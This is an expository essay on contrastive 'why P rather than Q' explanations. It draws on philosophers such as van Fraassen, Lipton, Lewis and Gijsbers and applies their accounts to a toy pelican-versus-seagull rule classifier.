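# Contrastive explanation of a single instance: why an input has one property rather than another

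## The question and how it differs from comparing two inputs

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the case and Q is not. Philosophers of science took up such questions around 1980, while trying to say exactly what an explanation explains. Computer scientists came to them by studying classifiers, which are programs that assign inputs to classes. People puzzled by a classifier's output often expected another class and want to know why the program did not assign that one. Tim Miller's survey of the philosophical and psychological research, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports that people explain an event relative to another that did not happen, even when nobody mentions the alternative.

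Take a bird. It has a pouch under its beak, it is large, it has a white body and webbed feet, and it has no grey wing. A classifier sorts birds by two rules:

1. A bird is a pelican if it has a beak pouch.
2. A bird is a seagull if it has no beak pouch, is small (under a metre), and has either a white body with webbed feet or a grey wing.

A classifier labels a bird "pelican", and we want to know why it is a pelican and not a seagull. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why this and not that?* and point out that the classifier's rules are not sound ornithology. The rules stand for criteria that a program might extract from data.

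An *instance* is one input to a classifier, described by its feature values. The bird is an instance with five features, each either present or absent. A *property* is anything an instance may satisfy, such as belonging to a class. In a contrastive question, the *fact* is the property the instance has (pelican), and the *foil* is the property it lacks that the questioner contrasts with the fact (seagull). The *contrast class* is the set of alternatives from which the questioner wants to single out the fact. Here its two members are pelican and seagull, but it would have more if the questioner were also considering cormorants.

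Five yes-or-no features allow 32 descriptions. Sixteen of these include a pouch, so rule 1 makes them pelicans. Of the other sixteen, five meet rule 2 and are seagulls. The remaining eleven, which include every large bird without a pouch, belong to neither class. Asking why the bird is a pelican rather than a seagull therefore contrasts it with five descriptions, while asking why it is a pelican rather than anything else contrasts it with sixteen.

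### How a change of contrast changes the question

The wording of a why-question often leaves the contrast open. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, illustrated this with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" A speaker who stresses "apple" may want to know why Adam chose that rather than some other fruit in the garden, while one who stresses "eat" may want to know why he ate it rather than hand it back to Eve untouched. Both ask about the same event in the same words, but "Because he was hungry" is a good answer only to the second speaker, since another fruit would have fed him too.

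Van Fraassen concluded that a why-question has a contrast class as part of its structure, though speakers seldom spell it out because the setting usually makes it plain. (Alan Garfinkel argued for a similar view at about the same time.)

The sentence can be stressed a third way, as "Why was it *Adam* who ate the apple?", which makes the alternatives other people. Likewise, in "Why is this bird a *pelican*?" the alternatives are other classes, while in "Why is *this bird* a pelican?" they are other birds. English distinguishes these two questions only by emphasis, and "rather than" can introduce either kind of alternative, which is one reason people confuse them.

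### One bird or two

Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber separated these questions by asking where the contrast falls. Their scheme has four types, which Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, restates for use in artificial intelligence:

| Type | General form | The bird |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does object *a* have property P? | Why is this bird a pelican? |
| P-contrast | Why does *a* have property P, rather than property Q? | Why is this bird a pelican, rather than a seagull? |
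| O-contrast | Why does *a* have property P, while object *b* has property Q? | Why is this bird a pelican, while that bird is a seagull? |
| T-contrast | Why does *a* have property P at time *t*, but property Q at time *t′*? | Why is this bird a pelican now, when as a small, grey-winged chick with no pouch it was a seagull? |

The letters stand for property, object and time. Weber and Van Bouwel (2002), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 3*, applied the three contrasts to the social sciences, defending explanations by social structure against the view that individual-level mechanisms always explain social facts best. For classifiers, a P-contrast can be called a *single-instance contrast* and an O-contrast a *two-instance contrast*. A T-contrast concerns one object, but the chick and the adult have different descriptions, so a classifier receives two inputs, as it would for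 two birds. Miller accordingly groups O- and T-contrasts as "bi-factual" questions, in which both outcomes occurred, and separates them from "counterfactual" questions, in which the foil is hypothetical.

The plain-fact question, "Why P?", is harder to classify. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) argues that it does have a contrast, because anyone who asks it with nothing more specific in mind can be taken to ask "Why P rather than not P?". On that reading, "Why is this bird a pelican?" is a single-instance contrast with a very broad foil, not being a pelican.

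Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, describe two imaginary neighbouring cities that have always had cholera epidemics at the same time, after heavy rain. One summer the rain comes, but only one city has an epidemic. The difference arises because the healthy city has built a sewage system since the last outbreak and the other has not. Rain contributes to cholera, but it fell on both cities, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The second city helps because, within the example, it is an actual case with a known history, which an investigator can compare with the first city's.

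The procedure is much the same with two birds. Suppose the second bird is a small seagull with no pouch, a white body, webbed feet and a grey wing. It differs from the pelican in three features: pouch, size and wing. Another seagull might also have a dark body and unwebbed feet, and it would differ from the pelican in all five features. The list of differences therefore depends on which seagull is used for the comparison. The single-instance question names only the class "seagull", which five descriptions fit, and doesn't specify one of them. Whoever answers must either choose a seagull to compare with the pelican or find an answer that doesn't require one.

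Gijsbers adds a reason to think that the two questions differ in structure. He uses the familiar example of paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get. He reads "Why did Smith, rather than Jones, get paresis?" as two requests, to explain why Smith got the disease and to explain why Jones did not. The same generalisation about syphilis has to be applied once to each man. He calls this a "contrast of parallels". When someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than throw it away, the explanation concerns only Adam, so a generalisation has to be applied only once. The distinction extends fairly easily to classifiers, since a two-instance question concerns two outputs and a single-instance question concerns only one.

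The motives for asking the two questions can still overlap. Weber and Van Bouwel note that 61% of Belgians of working age had jobs in 2006. One can ask why the figure was not 70%, the European Union's target, or why it was 61% in Belgium but 74.3% in the Netherlands. They think the second question serves basically the same purpose as the first, and that it mentions the Netherlands to show that the target is realistic. So a person who points at another bird may only want to know about this one, and the wording alone does not always show which question they mean.

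### Whether fact and foil could both have held

"Rather than" suggests that the fact and the foil exclude each other. For the bird they do, since rule 1 requires a beak pouch and rule 2 forbids one. Such a contrast is *incompatible*. If rule 2 did not include "has no beak pouch", a small bird with a pouch and a grey wing would be both a pelican and a seagull. The original bird is large, so it would still be only a pelican, and one could still ask why it is not a seagull. The contrast would then be *compatible*, because the fact and the foil could both have held.

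Contrasts between two classified birds are always compatible in this sense, at least when the classifier sorts each input separately, because classifying one bird as a pelican does not prevent the other from being classified as one too. Philosophers disagree about whether the fact and the foil must be incompatible when the contrast concerns a single instance. Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, holds that the questioner presupposes only that the fact occurred and the foil did not. It makes sense to ask why Johnson rather than Christie won the race, which they could not both have won. It also makes sense to ask why Jane rather than Frank won the Philosophy Prize, even if the committee sometimes awards two.

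Gijsbers is stricter and thinks that compatible contrasts make sense only in questions about two cases, not within a single case. Nobody asks why Adam ate the apple rather than wore a red sweater, unless doing one somehow ruled out the other. If Adam might have eaten both the apple and the pear, a correct answer to "Why the apple rather than the pear?" begins by correcting the question to "Why did he eat only the apple, rather than only the pear or both?"

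In practice the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Geibinger and colleagues follow Lipton in allowing compatible properties, but they formalise the question as why the instance has the fact without the foil, and compare this with having the foil without the fact. This is very nearly Gijsbers's correction. The comparison fails only when everything with the foil also has the fact. Every seagull is a seabird, for example, so "Why is it a seabird and not a seagull?" leaves no case of the foil without the fact to compare with. They therefore narrow the fact to "a seabird other than a seagull", which keeps the original question and makes the fact and foil incompatible.

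### The classifier as a formula

Exact definitions of an answer need the classifier in a form that one can calculate with. Geibinger and colleagues, like others before them, give each class a *class formula*, a logical formula that is true of exactly the inputs the classifier puts in that class. Writing ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the two rules become

pelican = pouch

seagull = ¬pouch ∧ small ∧ ((white ∧ webbed) ∨ grey)

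and the bird itself becomes

S = pouch ∧ ¬small ∧ white ∧ webbed ∧ ¬grey.

A description S *entails* a property P, written S ⊨ P, if every complete assignment of values to the five features that makes S true also makes P true. The bird's description gives values for all five features, so only one assignment fits it, and saying that it entails pelican means only that this bird is a pelican. Entailment is more informative with partial descriptions. Sixteen assignments fit "pouch", and all of them are pelicans, so pouch ⊨ pelican. Eight assignments fit "white body and webbed feet", but only four of them have a pouch, so this description does not entail pelican.

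In logic-based work on classifiers, the standard answer to the plain question of why an instance belongs to its class is a *sufficient reason*, also called an abductive explanation. This is a minimal set of the instance's feature values that fixes the classification whatever the other features are. For the bird, the pouch alone is a sufficient reason for "pelican". The pouch and the large size together also guarantee the class, but that set is not minimal because the size is unnecessary. The other four values together do not guarantee the class, because a large, white, web-footed bird with no grey wing and no pouch is neither a pelican nor a seagull. So the pouch is the only sufficient reason this bird has.

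Other birds have several minimal explanations. An example is the small seagull mentioned earlier, with no pouch, a white body, webbed feet and a grey wing. The absence of a pouch, the small size and the grey wing are enough to make it a seagull, and so are the absence of a pouch, the small size, the white body and the webbed feet. Both sets are minimal because neither is enough if any feature is removed, although one has three features and the other four. Some authors therefore distinguish between sets from which nothing can be removed and sets of the smallest possible size. The choice between these standards affects which explanation a program returns.

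A sufficient reason is defined for an instance and one class, without reference to a foil, so the pouch would be the sufficient reason for "pelican" whether the questioner had seagulls or cormorants in mind. The main accounts of contrastive explanation differ over what, if anything, the foil should add. Some philosophers split the question into "why a pelican?" and "why not a seagull?". Lipton and David Lewis looked for a cause that distinguishes the fact from the foil, and Miller rebuilt that idea with formal causal models. Much of the work on classifiers looks instead for the smallest change to the instance that would alter its class. Geibinger and colleagues look for a reason for each class, choosing the two so that they share as much as possible. Some methods for neural networks explain the difference between the two classes' scores. These accounts do not all give the same answer, even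 for one bird and two short rules.

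## Whether the question reduces to "why P?" and "why not Q?"

One proposal is that "Why is this bird a pelican rather than a seagull?" combines the ordinary questions "Why is it a pelican?" and "Why is it not a seagull?" If so, contrastive explanation needs no theory of its own, because any good account of ordinary explanation will cover it. Garfinkel and van Fraassen held nearly the opposite view, that even a plain "Why P?" contains an unspoken contrast, and that nobody can answer the question properly without knowing that contrast.

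### The case for contrast

Garfinkel's example is a joke about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A prison priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that's where the money is. (The real Sutton seems not to have said it. Banking Exchange's *The unexpurgated search for Willie Sutton* calls the line "the quote that never was".) Ylikoski (2001) explains in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation* that the priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks instead of leading an honest life, but Sutton tells him why he robs banks instead of gas stations or grocery stores. His answer might satisfy another robber, but it takes for granted that he will rob something, which is what puzzles the priest.

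Van Fraassen includes the contrast in his definition of a why-question, which has three parts: a *topic* P, a *contrast class* X that includes the topic, and a *relevance relation* R, which settles what sort of reason the questioner wants. The third part is necessary because two questions can share a topic and a contrast class but need different answers. Suppose a father asks his son why the porch light is on. Normally he wants a motive, such as that they are expecting company. But if the two are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit, he wants to know whether the current is reaching the bulb through the switch. In both cases, the contrast is between the light being on and the light being off.

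The answer "Because A" then claims that the topic is true, that every other member of the contrast class is false, and that A is true. A must also bear the relation R to the topic and contrast class together, or it doesn't answer this question. The question presupposes the first two of these claims, and also that some relevant reason exists. When we know that one of these presuppositions is false, we should reject the question instead of answering it. For example, someone who asks why our bird is a pelican rather than a large bird has wrongly assumed that it isn't large.

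Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it favours the topic over the alternatives. His example shows that this differs from making the topic more likely. Ten of a thousand possible outcomes share 99% of the probability equally, so each has a probability of 0.099. New information lowers the first outcome to 0.09 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, giving each about 0.001. The first outcome is now about a hundred times as probable as any rival, whereas before it was tied with nine others. The information therefore favours it over the alternatives, though it would count against that outcome considered alone. Van Fraassen was less confident in this part of his theory than in the rest, and he proposed no exact measure of favouring.

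### The case for reducing it

Dennis Temple (1988) and John Carroll (1997, 1999) argued that "Why P rather than Q?" means only "Why P and not-Q?" The proposal extends easily to a larger contrast class, where *Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions* describes the question as asking why P is true and every other member is false.

The view is attractive because the two phrasings sound nearly synonymous, and a theory that can explain why P is true can presumably also explain why Q is false. It also fits Temple's observation that someone who asks "Why P?" is often just puzzled about P and has no particular alternative in mind. A defender of the reduction can say that Sutton did explain why he robbed banks, and that the priest wanted to hear something else about the same fact.

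Even van Fraassen's definition gives the reduction some support. Apart from the reason A, a direct answer asserts only that the topic is true and the other members of the contrast class are false, which is Temple's conjunction. Beyond that, the contrast affects only which reasons are relevant and how good they are. So the two sides disagree about whether a reason can explain P rather than Q without explaining both P and not-Q, or explain both without explaining P rather than Q.

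Ylikoski distinguishes a weak version of the reduction, in which one explains the single fact that P and not-Q, from a strong version, in which one explains P and not-Q separately. He thinks the weak version is uninformative, because its "and" has to mean more than an ordinary "and". David-Hillel Ruben had pointed out that someone could explain why snow is white and why grass is not red without explaining why snow is white rather than grass red, since the fact and the foil have to be related somehow.

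Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, requires that an inquirer could reasonably have expected the foil in the circumstances that led people to accept the fact. Copernicus's opponents, for instance, thought that if the Earth moved, the stars should appear to shift over the year, so it made sense to ask why the stars were fixed rather than shifting. Ruben's objection matters little for classifiers, because pelican and seagull are rival labels for the same input, which already connects them.

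### Two plays and a race

Lipton raises a more serious difficulty in *Inference to the Best Explanation*. He imagines that he went to see the play *Jumpers* on an evening when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. It may not explain why he went to *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If it doesn't, he has answered "Why P rather than Q?" without answering "Why P?", which is impossible under the strong version of the reduction.

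Carroll replied that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*, and that denying this would be implausible. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, objects that a preference only ranks alternatives. A voter may choose Clinton over Trump because he dislikes Trump more, but that doesn't explain why he didn't vote for a third candidate. Gijsbers also imagines someone who repeatedly stabs his own hand and explains that putting it in a fire would hurt even more. This may explain why he chose the knife rather than the fire, but not why he is stabbing himself. Carroll's reply is hard to accept in these cases.

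Lipton also argues that the reduction is insensitive to the foil. If P and Q exclude each other, we could explain P and add that Q was therefore impossible, but the same two steps would work for any other foil that P excludes. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he does particularly well. Williams also does well at altitude, but Christie doesn't. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but it can't explain why he won rather than Williams. Shan points out in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* that when P excludes Q, "P and not-Q" is logically equivalent to P, so mentioning the foil adds nothing. In Shan's example, Donald Trump's majority of the electoral votes may explain why he became president in 2016, but anyone who asks why he rather than Hillary Clinton became president wants to know why he won the majority and she didn't.

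A defender of the reduction can reply by setting a higher standard for explanations. Lipton says that being in the mood for a philosophical play would not explain going to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, because both are philosophical. Gijsbers answers that it would not explain going to *Jumpers* either, because another philosophical play was on that evening. By the same standard, the altitude doesn't explain Johnson's win if the race included another altitude specialist. A full explanation would show how he beat everyone, so we should expect it to work against every foil.

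But this reply makes the problem with the *Jumpers* example worse, because the more an explanation of P has to contain, the less plausible it is that a preference between two plays is enough. Under a lenient standard, an answer can satisfy the reduction without distinguishing the fact from the foil, while a strict standard requires more than the questioner asked for.

### Taking "P or Q" for granted

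According to Gijsbers, if you ask me why I went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, I can take it as given that I went to one or the other. But if you know that I hate the theatre and ask only why I went to *Jumpers*, my answer must explain why I went to a play at all.

The reduction could accommodate this by letting the explanations of P and not-Q take "P or Q" as given. In 2011 Gijsbers thought that this repair defeated its purpose, because only a contrastive question permits that assumption, so the contrast remains. Besides, once "P or Q" is given, explaining P also explains not-Q, so there are no longer two explanations to conjoin. By 2018 he was more favourable to the repaired version, which he found in the work of Christopher Hitchcock (1999). Hitchcock counts a factor as relevant to P if it changes the probability of P, given what we already know. For a contrastive question, he adds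 "P or Q" to that knowledge. Shan doubts whether a plain explanation with such a restriction is still non-contrastive. The doubt is fair, but the two sides now agree about how the explanation works.

From this diagnosis Gijsbers derives a rule for comparing questions. Suppose one question asks why P rather than Q, and another asks why P′ rather than Q′. The one about P and Q is no harder than the other exactly when

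P′ → P and Q → Q′,

where the arrow means "implies". The first condition lets the fact become less specific. If I can explain why I went to *Candide* rather than read a book, I can explain why I went to a play rather than read a book. The second lets the foil become more specific. Whatever explains why I went to *Jumpers* rather than read a book also explains why I went rather than read *Gravity's Rainbow* for the twenty-second time.

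Being a seagull implies not being a pelican, so by the rule, "Why a pelican rather than a seagull?" is at least as easy as "Why a pelican rather than not a pelican?", which is how Gijsbers reads the plain "Why a pelican?" More generally, adding an incompatible foil never makes a question harder. Lipton thinks it sometimes does, as when "Kate wrote a good essay" seems to explain why she won a prize but not why she won it rather than Frank, who also wrote a good one. Gijsbers treats this case the same way as the philosophical plays. He holds that if Frank's essay was good too, the quality of Kate's didn't explain her prize. The rule doesn't cover compatible foils, as with Smith and Jones, because he takes such questions as two requests.

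### The reduction applied to the bird

The classifier's rules make every pelican a non-seagull, so "pelican and not seagull" is true of the same sixteen descriptions as "pelican", and the pouch is again the bird's only sufficient reason for it. The strong version gives nearly the same result, because the pouch explains both why the bird is a pelican and why it is not a seagull. The bird's large size would also be a sufficient reason for its not being a seagull, but the explanation can leave it out since the pouch explains both facts.

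The reduction also gives the same answer when the foil changes. Suppose the classifier had a third class, cormorants, with no pouch, a dark body and webbed feet. The answer would again be the pouch, although our bird differs from cormorants in having a white body and from seagulls in being large.

Gijsbers's argument about irrelevant details suggests that leaving out the bird's size is no loss. He discusses Wesley Salmon's example of someone who explains that John Jones did not get pregnant because he is male and takes birth control pills. Mentioning the pills spoils the explanation because it suggests that they made a difference. They made none, since Jones is male, though they might have for someone else. The bird's size is irrelevant in the same way. Given the pouch, the bird could not be a seagull whatever its size, although size would matter if it had no pouch. On this view, "because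 it has a pouch and is large" is as bad an explanation as the one about Jones.

Still, an answer that mentions only the pouch can mislead people into thinking that the bird would have been a seagull without it. A large bird with no pouch belongs to neither class. Our bird fails two of the requirements for being a seagull, and the answer gives only one. Nobody wonders what it would have taken for Jones to get pregnant, but a person who expected the classifier to say "seagull" may well wonder what would have made it do so. The omission is therefore harmless if the questioner wants to know what rules out the foil, but not if they want to know how the bird falls short of it.

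If the explanation may assume that the bird is a pelican or a seagull, size becomes relevant again. Twenty-one descriptions fit one class or the other. Eight of these are large, and all eight are pelicans, so "because it is large" is enough to single out the pelican. Without the assumption it is not enough, because only eight of the sixteen large descriptions are pelicans. Hitchcock's test gives a similar result. If all 32 descriptions are equally likely, learning that the bird is large leaves the probability of "pelican" at one half. If we already know that the bird is a pelican or a seagull, learning this raises the probability from 16/21, or about 0.76, to 1.

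This case closely resembles the *Jumpers* case, but Lipton's preference contributed to his going to *Jumpers*, whereas the bird's size contributes nothing to its being a pelican, since a small bird with a pouch would be one too. The size only eliminates the alternative. Taking "P or Q" for granted determines what an answer may assume, but not which of the facts that then settle the matter also explain it. Gijsbers leaves that to more specific theories of explanation.

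### Whether every explanation is contrastive

*Contrastivists* follow van Fraassen and Garfinkel in thinking that all explanations are contrastive. *Non-contrastivists* think that plain explanation is more basic and that contrastive explanation derives from it.

Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick offered a counterexample to contrastivism in which someone asks why a sample of copper burns green, without wondering why it doesn't burn red. A contrastivist can answer that the contrast is with other colours in general. Gijsbers gives a harder case, in which a person asks why there is a green flame here and rejects every proposed contrast, whether with other colours or with no flame. The contrastivist can then only suggest "rather than its not being the case that there is a green flame here". Ruben called this sort of addition a "tedious pleonasm". Being allowed to assume "P or not-P" adds nothing,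 since logic already guarantees it. In 2011 Gijsbers accepted the addition for the sake of a unified theory, but in a later article he treats the charge that it is ad hoc as a serious problem.

Michael Strevens (2008) argues that the addition actually refutes contrastivism. Shan sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If all explanations are contrastive, an explanation of P is really an explanation of why P rather than not-P.
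2. To explain why P rather than not-P, one must explain why not-P did not occur.
3. To explain P, one need not explain why not-P did not occur.
4. So not all explanations are contrastive.

Shan notes that a contrastivist may deny the first step, because the hidden contrast could be some alternative narrower than not-P. Strevens's argument can be restated with that alternative in place of not-P, but it then depends on whether any explanation lacks a contrast, which is the point in dispute. Shan illustrates the appeal of the third step with rising sea temperatures. Scientists who ask why sea temperatures are rising are looking for a cause. To explain why temperatures are rising rather than not, they would also have to show why that cause outweighs whatever is cooling the water.

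The argument treats not-P as a separate event whose causes might need investigating. That may be reasonable for the sea, but it does not work for a classifier. "Not a non-pelican" and "pelican" are the same formula and have the same sufficient reasons, so steps 2 and 3 cannot both be true of the bird.

Ylikoski defends a more modest contrastivism, claiming only that we can analyse any explanation as contrastive and that doing so usually helps. His thesis concerns what an explanation actually explains, whatever the asker had in mind, so Temple's observation about people who are simply puzzled by P does not undermine it.

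Gijsbers's later article tries to end the dispute. A non-contrastive explanation of P would be a full one, covering everything that made a difference to P, and a contrastive explanation is a fragment of it. Suppose I see my colleague Peter fall past my third-floor window. Hearing that he was passing the fifth floor a second ago and that nothing stopped him doesn't help me, even though this was sufficient for his passing my window. I want to know why he isn't safely inside. But a complete answer even to that question would be endless. It would include that Peter jumped, that he was suicidal, that he saw no psychiatrist because he had distrusted doctors since they amputated the wrong leg, and so on. Both kinds of question get only partial answers in practice, and Gijsbers concludes that the two camps are arguing about how to use the word "explanation".

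Shan replies that if nobody can give a non-contrastive explanation, he doubts the distinction is worth keeping. He adds that, on Gijsbers's account, people usually want to explain "doubly contrastive" facts, such as how Peter's attitude to doctors, rather than some other attitude, caused him to fall rather than be safely inside. This misreads Gijsbers, who says it would be a stretch to describe everyday questions that way.

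Van Fraassen had already given a better reason to doubt that contrastive explanations add up to a full one. After a fatal car crash, a town planner blames the tall shrubbery at the turning and a mechanic blames the brakes. The planner holds the state of the car fixed and considers a different road, while the mechanic does the reverse. Van Fraassen argues that one cannot do both at once. An all-knowing being would have the information to answer every such question, but van Fraassen denies that this information would by itself be an explanation.

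A full explanation is feasible for a classifier with two short rules, so we can use one to test whether contrastive answers are parts of the full explanation. Only the pouch makes a difference to whether a bird is a pelican. If an answer to "Why a pelican rather than a seagull?" must come from the things that made the difference to its being a pelican, the only possible answer is the pouch. If the answer can be anything that settles the matter once we assume the bird is a pelican or a seagull, its large size is enough, even though size is not part of the full explanation. Gijsbers offers both ways of understanding a partial explanation and regards their effect as much the same, but they give different answers for this bird.

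## Answering with a causal difference: Lewis and Lipton

A contrastive answer leaves out most of what led to an event, so a theory of such answers needs a rule for choosing which part to keep. Lewis gave a short one in his 1986 essay *Causal Explanation*. Lipton found cases where Lewis's rule fails and replaced it with the one that computer scientists now cite most often.

### Lewis's rule

Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which contains its causes, their causes, and so on. The history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and further back the driver's upbringing and the building of the road. Nobody could recount the whole history, so every answer to a why-question is partial. People therefore need ways to indicate which part they want, such as naming an alternative.

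According to Lewis, we explain why P rather than Q occurred by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had occurred.

In 1979 Lewis visited Monash University in Melbourne. If someone asks why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, he can answer that Monash invited him. The invitation was a cause of his going to Melbourne, and if he had gone to Oxford instead, the invitation presumably would not have been a cause of that trip. It would be wrong to answer that he likes places with good friends, good philosophy, cool weather, nice scenery and plenty of trains. That preference did help bring him to Melbourne, but it would have helped just as much to bring him to any of the other three.

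The rule also covers contrasts that a speaker makes only by emphasis. If someone asks why Lewis *flew* to Brisbane, his reasons for wanting to be there don't answer the question, because they would have been causes of the journey however he travelled. A good answer is that he had too little time for the train, since that couldn't have been a cause of his taking the train.

Suppose that an atom of radon-222, which has a 50% chance of decaying within the next 3.825 days, does decay in that time. Its history up to the decay is no different from the history it would have had if it had stayed intact, so by Lewis's rule nothing explains why it decayed rather than not. Lewis accepts this result for chance events, but he thinks we can still answer the plain question of why the atom decayed by describing the decay's causal history. This conflicts with Gijsbers's proposal to read "Why P?" as "Why P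 rather than not P?", since for Lewis only the first question has an answer here.

Lipton credits the rule with making the answer depend on the foil. The rule gives the right results for Johnson's race, since the altitude would have been a cause of Williams's winning but not of Christie's.

### Three problems for the rule

Suppose Smith and Jones both had untreated syphilis, but only Smith got paresis. Smith's syphilis can't explain why he, rather than Jones, got paresis, because Jones had syphilis too. But it passes Lewis's test, because it was a cause of Smith's paresis and would not have been a cause of Jones's, which would have come from Jones's own infection. Lipton gives a similar example about famine. If neither India nor Egypt has stored any food, India's lack of reserves can't explain why India, rather than Egypt, had a famine. Yet it passes the test, because it would not have caused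 a famine in Egypt. When the fact and the foil concern different people or places, almost any cause of the fact passes the test, because it would not have been a cause of the foil.

A defender of Lewis could say that he never meant the rule for such cases. His examples all concern options open to one traveller. And if Gijsbers is right that the question about Smith and Jones is really two questions, Jones's paresis was never an alternative to Smith's.

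That defence doesn't help with Lipton's second case, which has only one traveller. Suppose Monash and Oxford both invited Lewis, and he could not go to both. The Monash invitation no longer explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. But it still satisfies the rule, because it was a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

The obvious repair is to apply the rule to types of cause instead of particular causes, so that we can cite a cause only if nothing of its type would have caused Q. This gives the right result when both universities invite Lewis. Assuming he goes only where he is invited, *an* invitation would have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so invitations can't explain his choice. But the same reasoning applies when only Monash invites him, because if he had gone to Oxford, it would still have been because of an invitation. The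 repaired rule therefore rules out the good explanation that Lewis started with.

### The difference condition

Lipton found a better model in John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a nineteenth-century account of how controlled experiments reveal causes. Mill compares two instances, one in which an effect occurs and one in which it doesn't. If they share every possible cause except one, which is present only where the effect occurs, we may infer that it is a cause of the effect. A doctor who didn't know what causes paresis could compare Smith's medical history with Jones's. If the only plausible difference was that Smith had had syphilis, the doctor could conclude that syphilis causes paresis.

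Mill starts with effects and looks for causes, while someone giving an explanation may already know the causes and only have to choose among them. Lipton proposed using the same comparison to choose. He called the resulting rule the *difference condition*, and Miller quotes its 1990 wording. An answer to "Why P rather than Q?" has to identify a causal difference with two parts: something that caused P, and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q".

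Lewis asks whether the Monash invitation would have been a cause of a trip to Oxford that never happened. Lipton asks whether Oxford actually sent an invitation. Miller puts the two rules side by side in symbols, roughly as follows, where H(P) is the history of P, H(Q) is the history Q would have had, and H(not-Q) is the actual history of Q's not happening:

Lewis: c causes P, where c is in H(P) and c is not in H(Q).

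Lipton: c causes P and c′ causes Q, where c is in H(P) and c′ is not in H(not-Q).

Lewis's answer is a single event, c. Lipton's is a pair, made up of something that happened and something that didn't. The two rules come apart in the cases above:

| Case | Lewis's rule, particular causes | Lewis's rule, types of cause | Difference condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Monash invites Lewis | Invitation explains | Doesn't explain | Explains |
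| Monash and Oxford both invite him | Explains | Doesn't explain | Doesn't explain |
| Only Smith has syphilis | Syphilis explains | Doesn't explain | Explains |
| Smith and Jones both have syphilis | Explains | Doesn't explain | Doesn't explain |

Each version of Lewis's rule gives the same verdict in all four rows, because neither depends on whether Oxford really invited him or Jones really had syphilis. The difference condition does, and its verdict is intuitively right in every row. It also gives the right verdict when the foil changes. A drought in India may explain why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, when there was no drought, but not why the famine was in India rather than in another country that also had a drought. If Johnson took steroids, this explains why he won rather than a runner who took none, but not why he won rather than another runner who took them.

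In Lewis's sense, an event's causal history contains only its causes. Even if Jones had syphilis, it did not cause him to stay free of paresis, so it isn't in the causal history of his staying free of it. If "history" in the condition has this sense, the condition would wrongly allow Smith's syphilis as an explanation when both men were infected. The second edition of Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* avoids the problem by requiring the absence of a corresponding event "in the case of not-Q", as quoted in a review by Lyons (2006). Jones's syphilis is part of his case regardless of what it caused.

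### What the condition leaves open

Lipton calls the model too simple and lists several questions a fuller account would have to answer. One of them, what to do when there is only one actual case, matters a great deal for classifiers. Lyons notes that Lipton also readily concedes that the account doesn't cover every explanation.

First, the condition compares types of event, and any event belongs to many types. Suppose again that both universities invited Lewis. The Monash letter doesn't explain his choice if we describe it as an invitation, because Oxford sent one too. But if we describe it as an invitation from Australia, Oxford sent no invitation of that type, and the letter seems to explain his choice. So the condition needs a limit on how narrowly we may describe a cause, or the problem with Lewis's rule returns.

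We also need to know which absences "correspond". Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton thinks the relevant absence is usually clear in practice, though he wants a principled way to identify it.

Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, offer one for description logics, which are formal languages for stating what classes things belong to and how they are related. In their example, a company hires qualified AI experts, and anyone who publishes in a field of AI counts as an AI expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob in mathematics. Why did the company hire Alice and not Bob? Their method works in three steps:

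1. Find a minimal set of statements that proves that Alice gets the job.
2. Find what we would have to add to the known facts to prove that Bob gets it.
3. Delete each statement about Alice that has a true counterpart about Bob, where the counterpart is the same statement with his name in place of hers.

The method drops "Alice is qualified" because Bob is qualified too. It keeps "Alice publishes in machine learning", and the corresponding absence is that Bob doesn't. Bob would also have got the job if he had worked in machine learning without publishing in it, but the method selects the missing statement that matches the one about Alice. When the question is about one individual and two classes, such as why Bob is a theorist rather than an AI expert, the method swaps the names of the classes instead.

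This gives the right absence for Lewis's trip. Replacing "Monash" with "Oxford" in "Monash invited Lewis" gives "Oxford invited Lewis", which doesn't mention Cambridge. But the method matches statements by their form, so it could miss corresponding facts that are stated in different terms. It also works with the premises of a proof, which need not be causes.

Mahmood and colleagues also argue that an answer can meet Lipton's condition and still be hard to understand. Bob would have got the job if mathematics counted as a field of AI, so an answer could give the reasons for hiring Alice and add that mathematics is not a field of AI. But readers would see what this had to do with Bob only if they also knew that he publishes in mathematics. Their explanations therefore include relevant facts about Bob that are true as well as the ones that are missing.

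Lipton also asks whether the absent event must have been able to bring about the foil. If Lewis had sworn never to set foot in Oxford, an invitation would not have got him there, so the lack of one seems a poor explanation of why he went to Monash instead. Lipton leaves the question undecided, but Miller's symbolic formulation answers it by requiring that c′ be a cause of Q.

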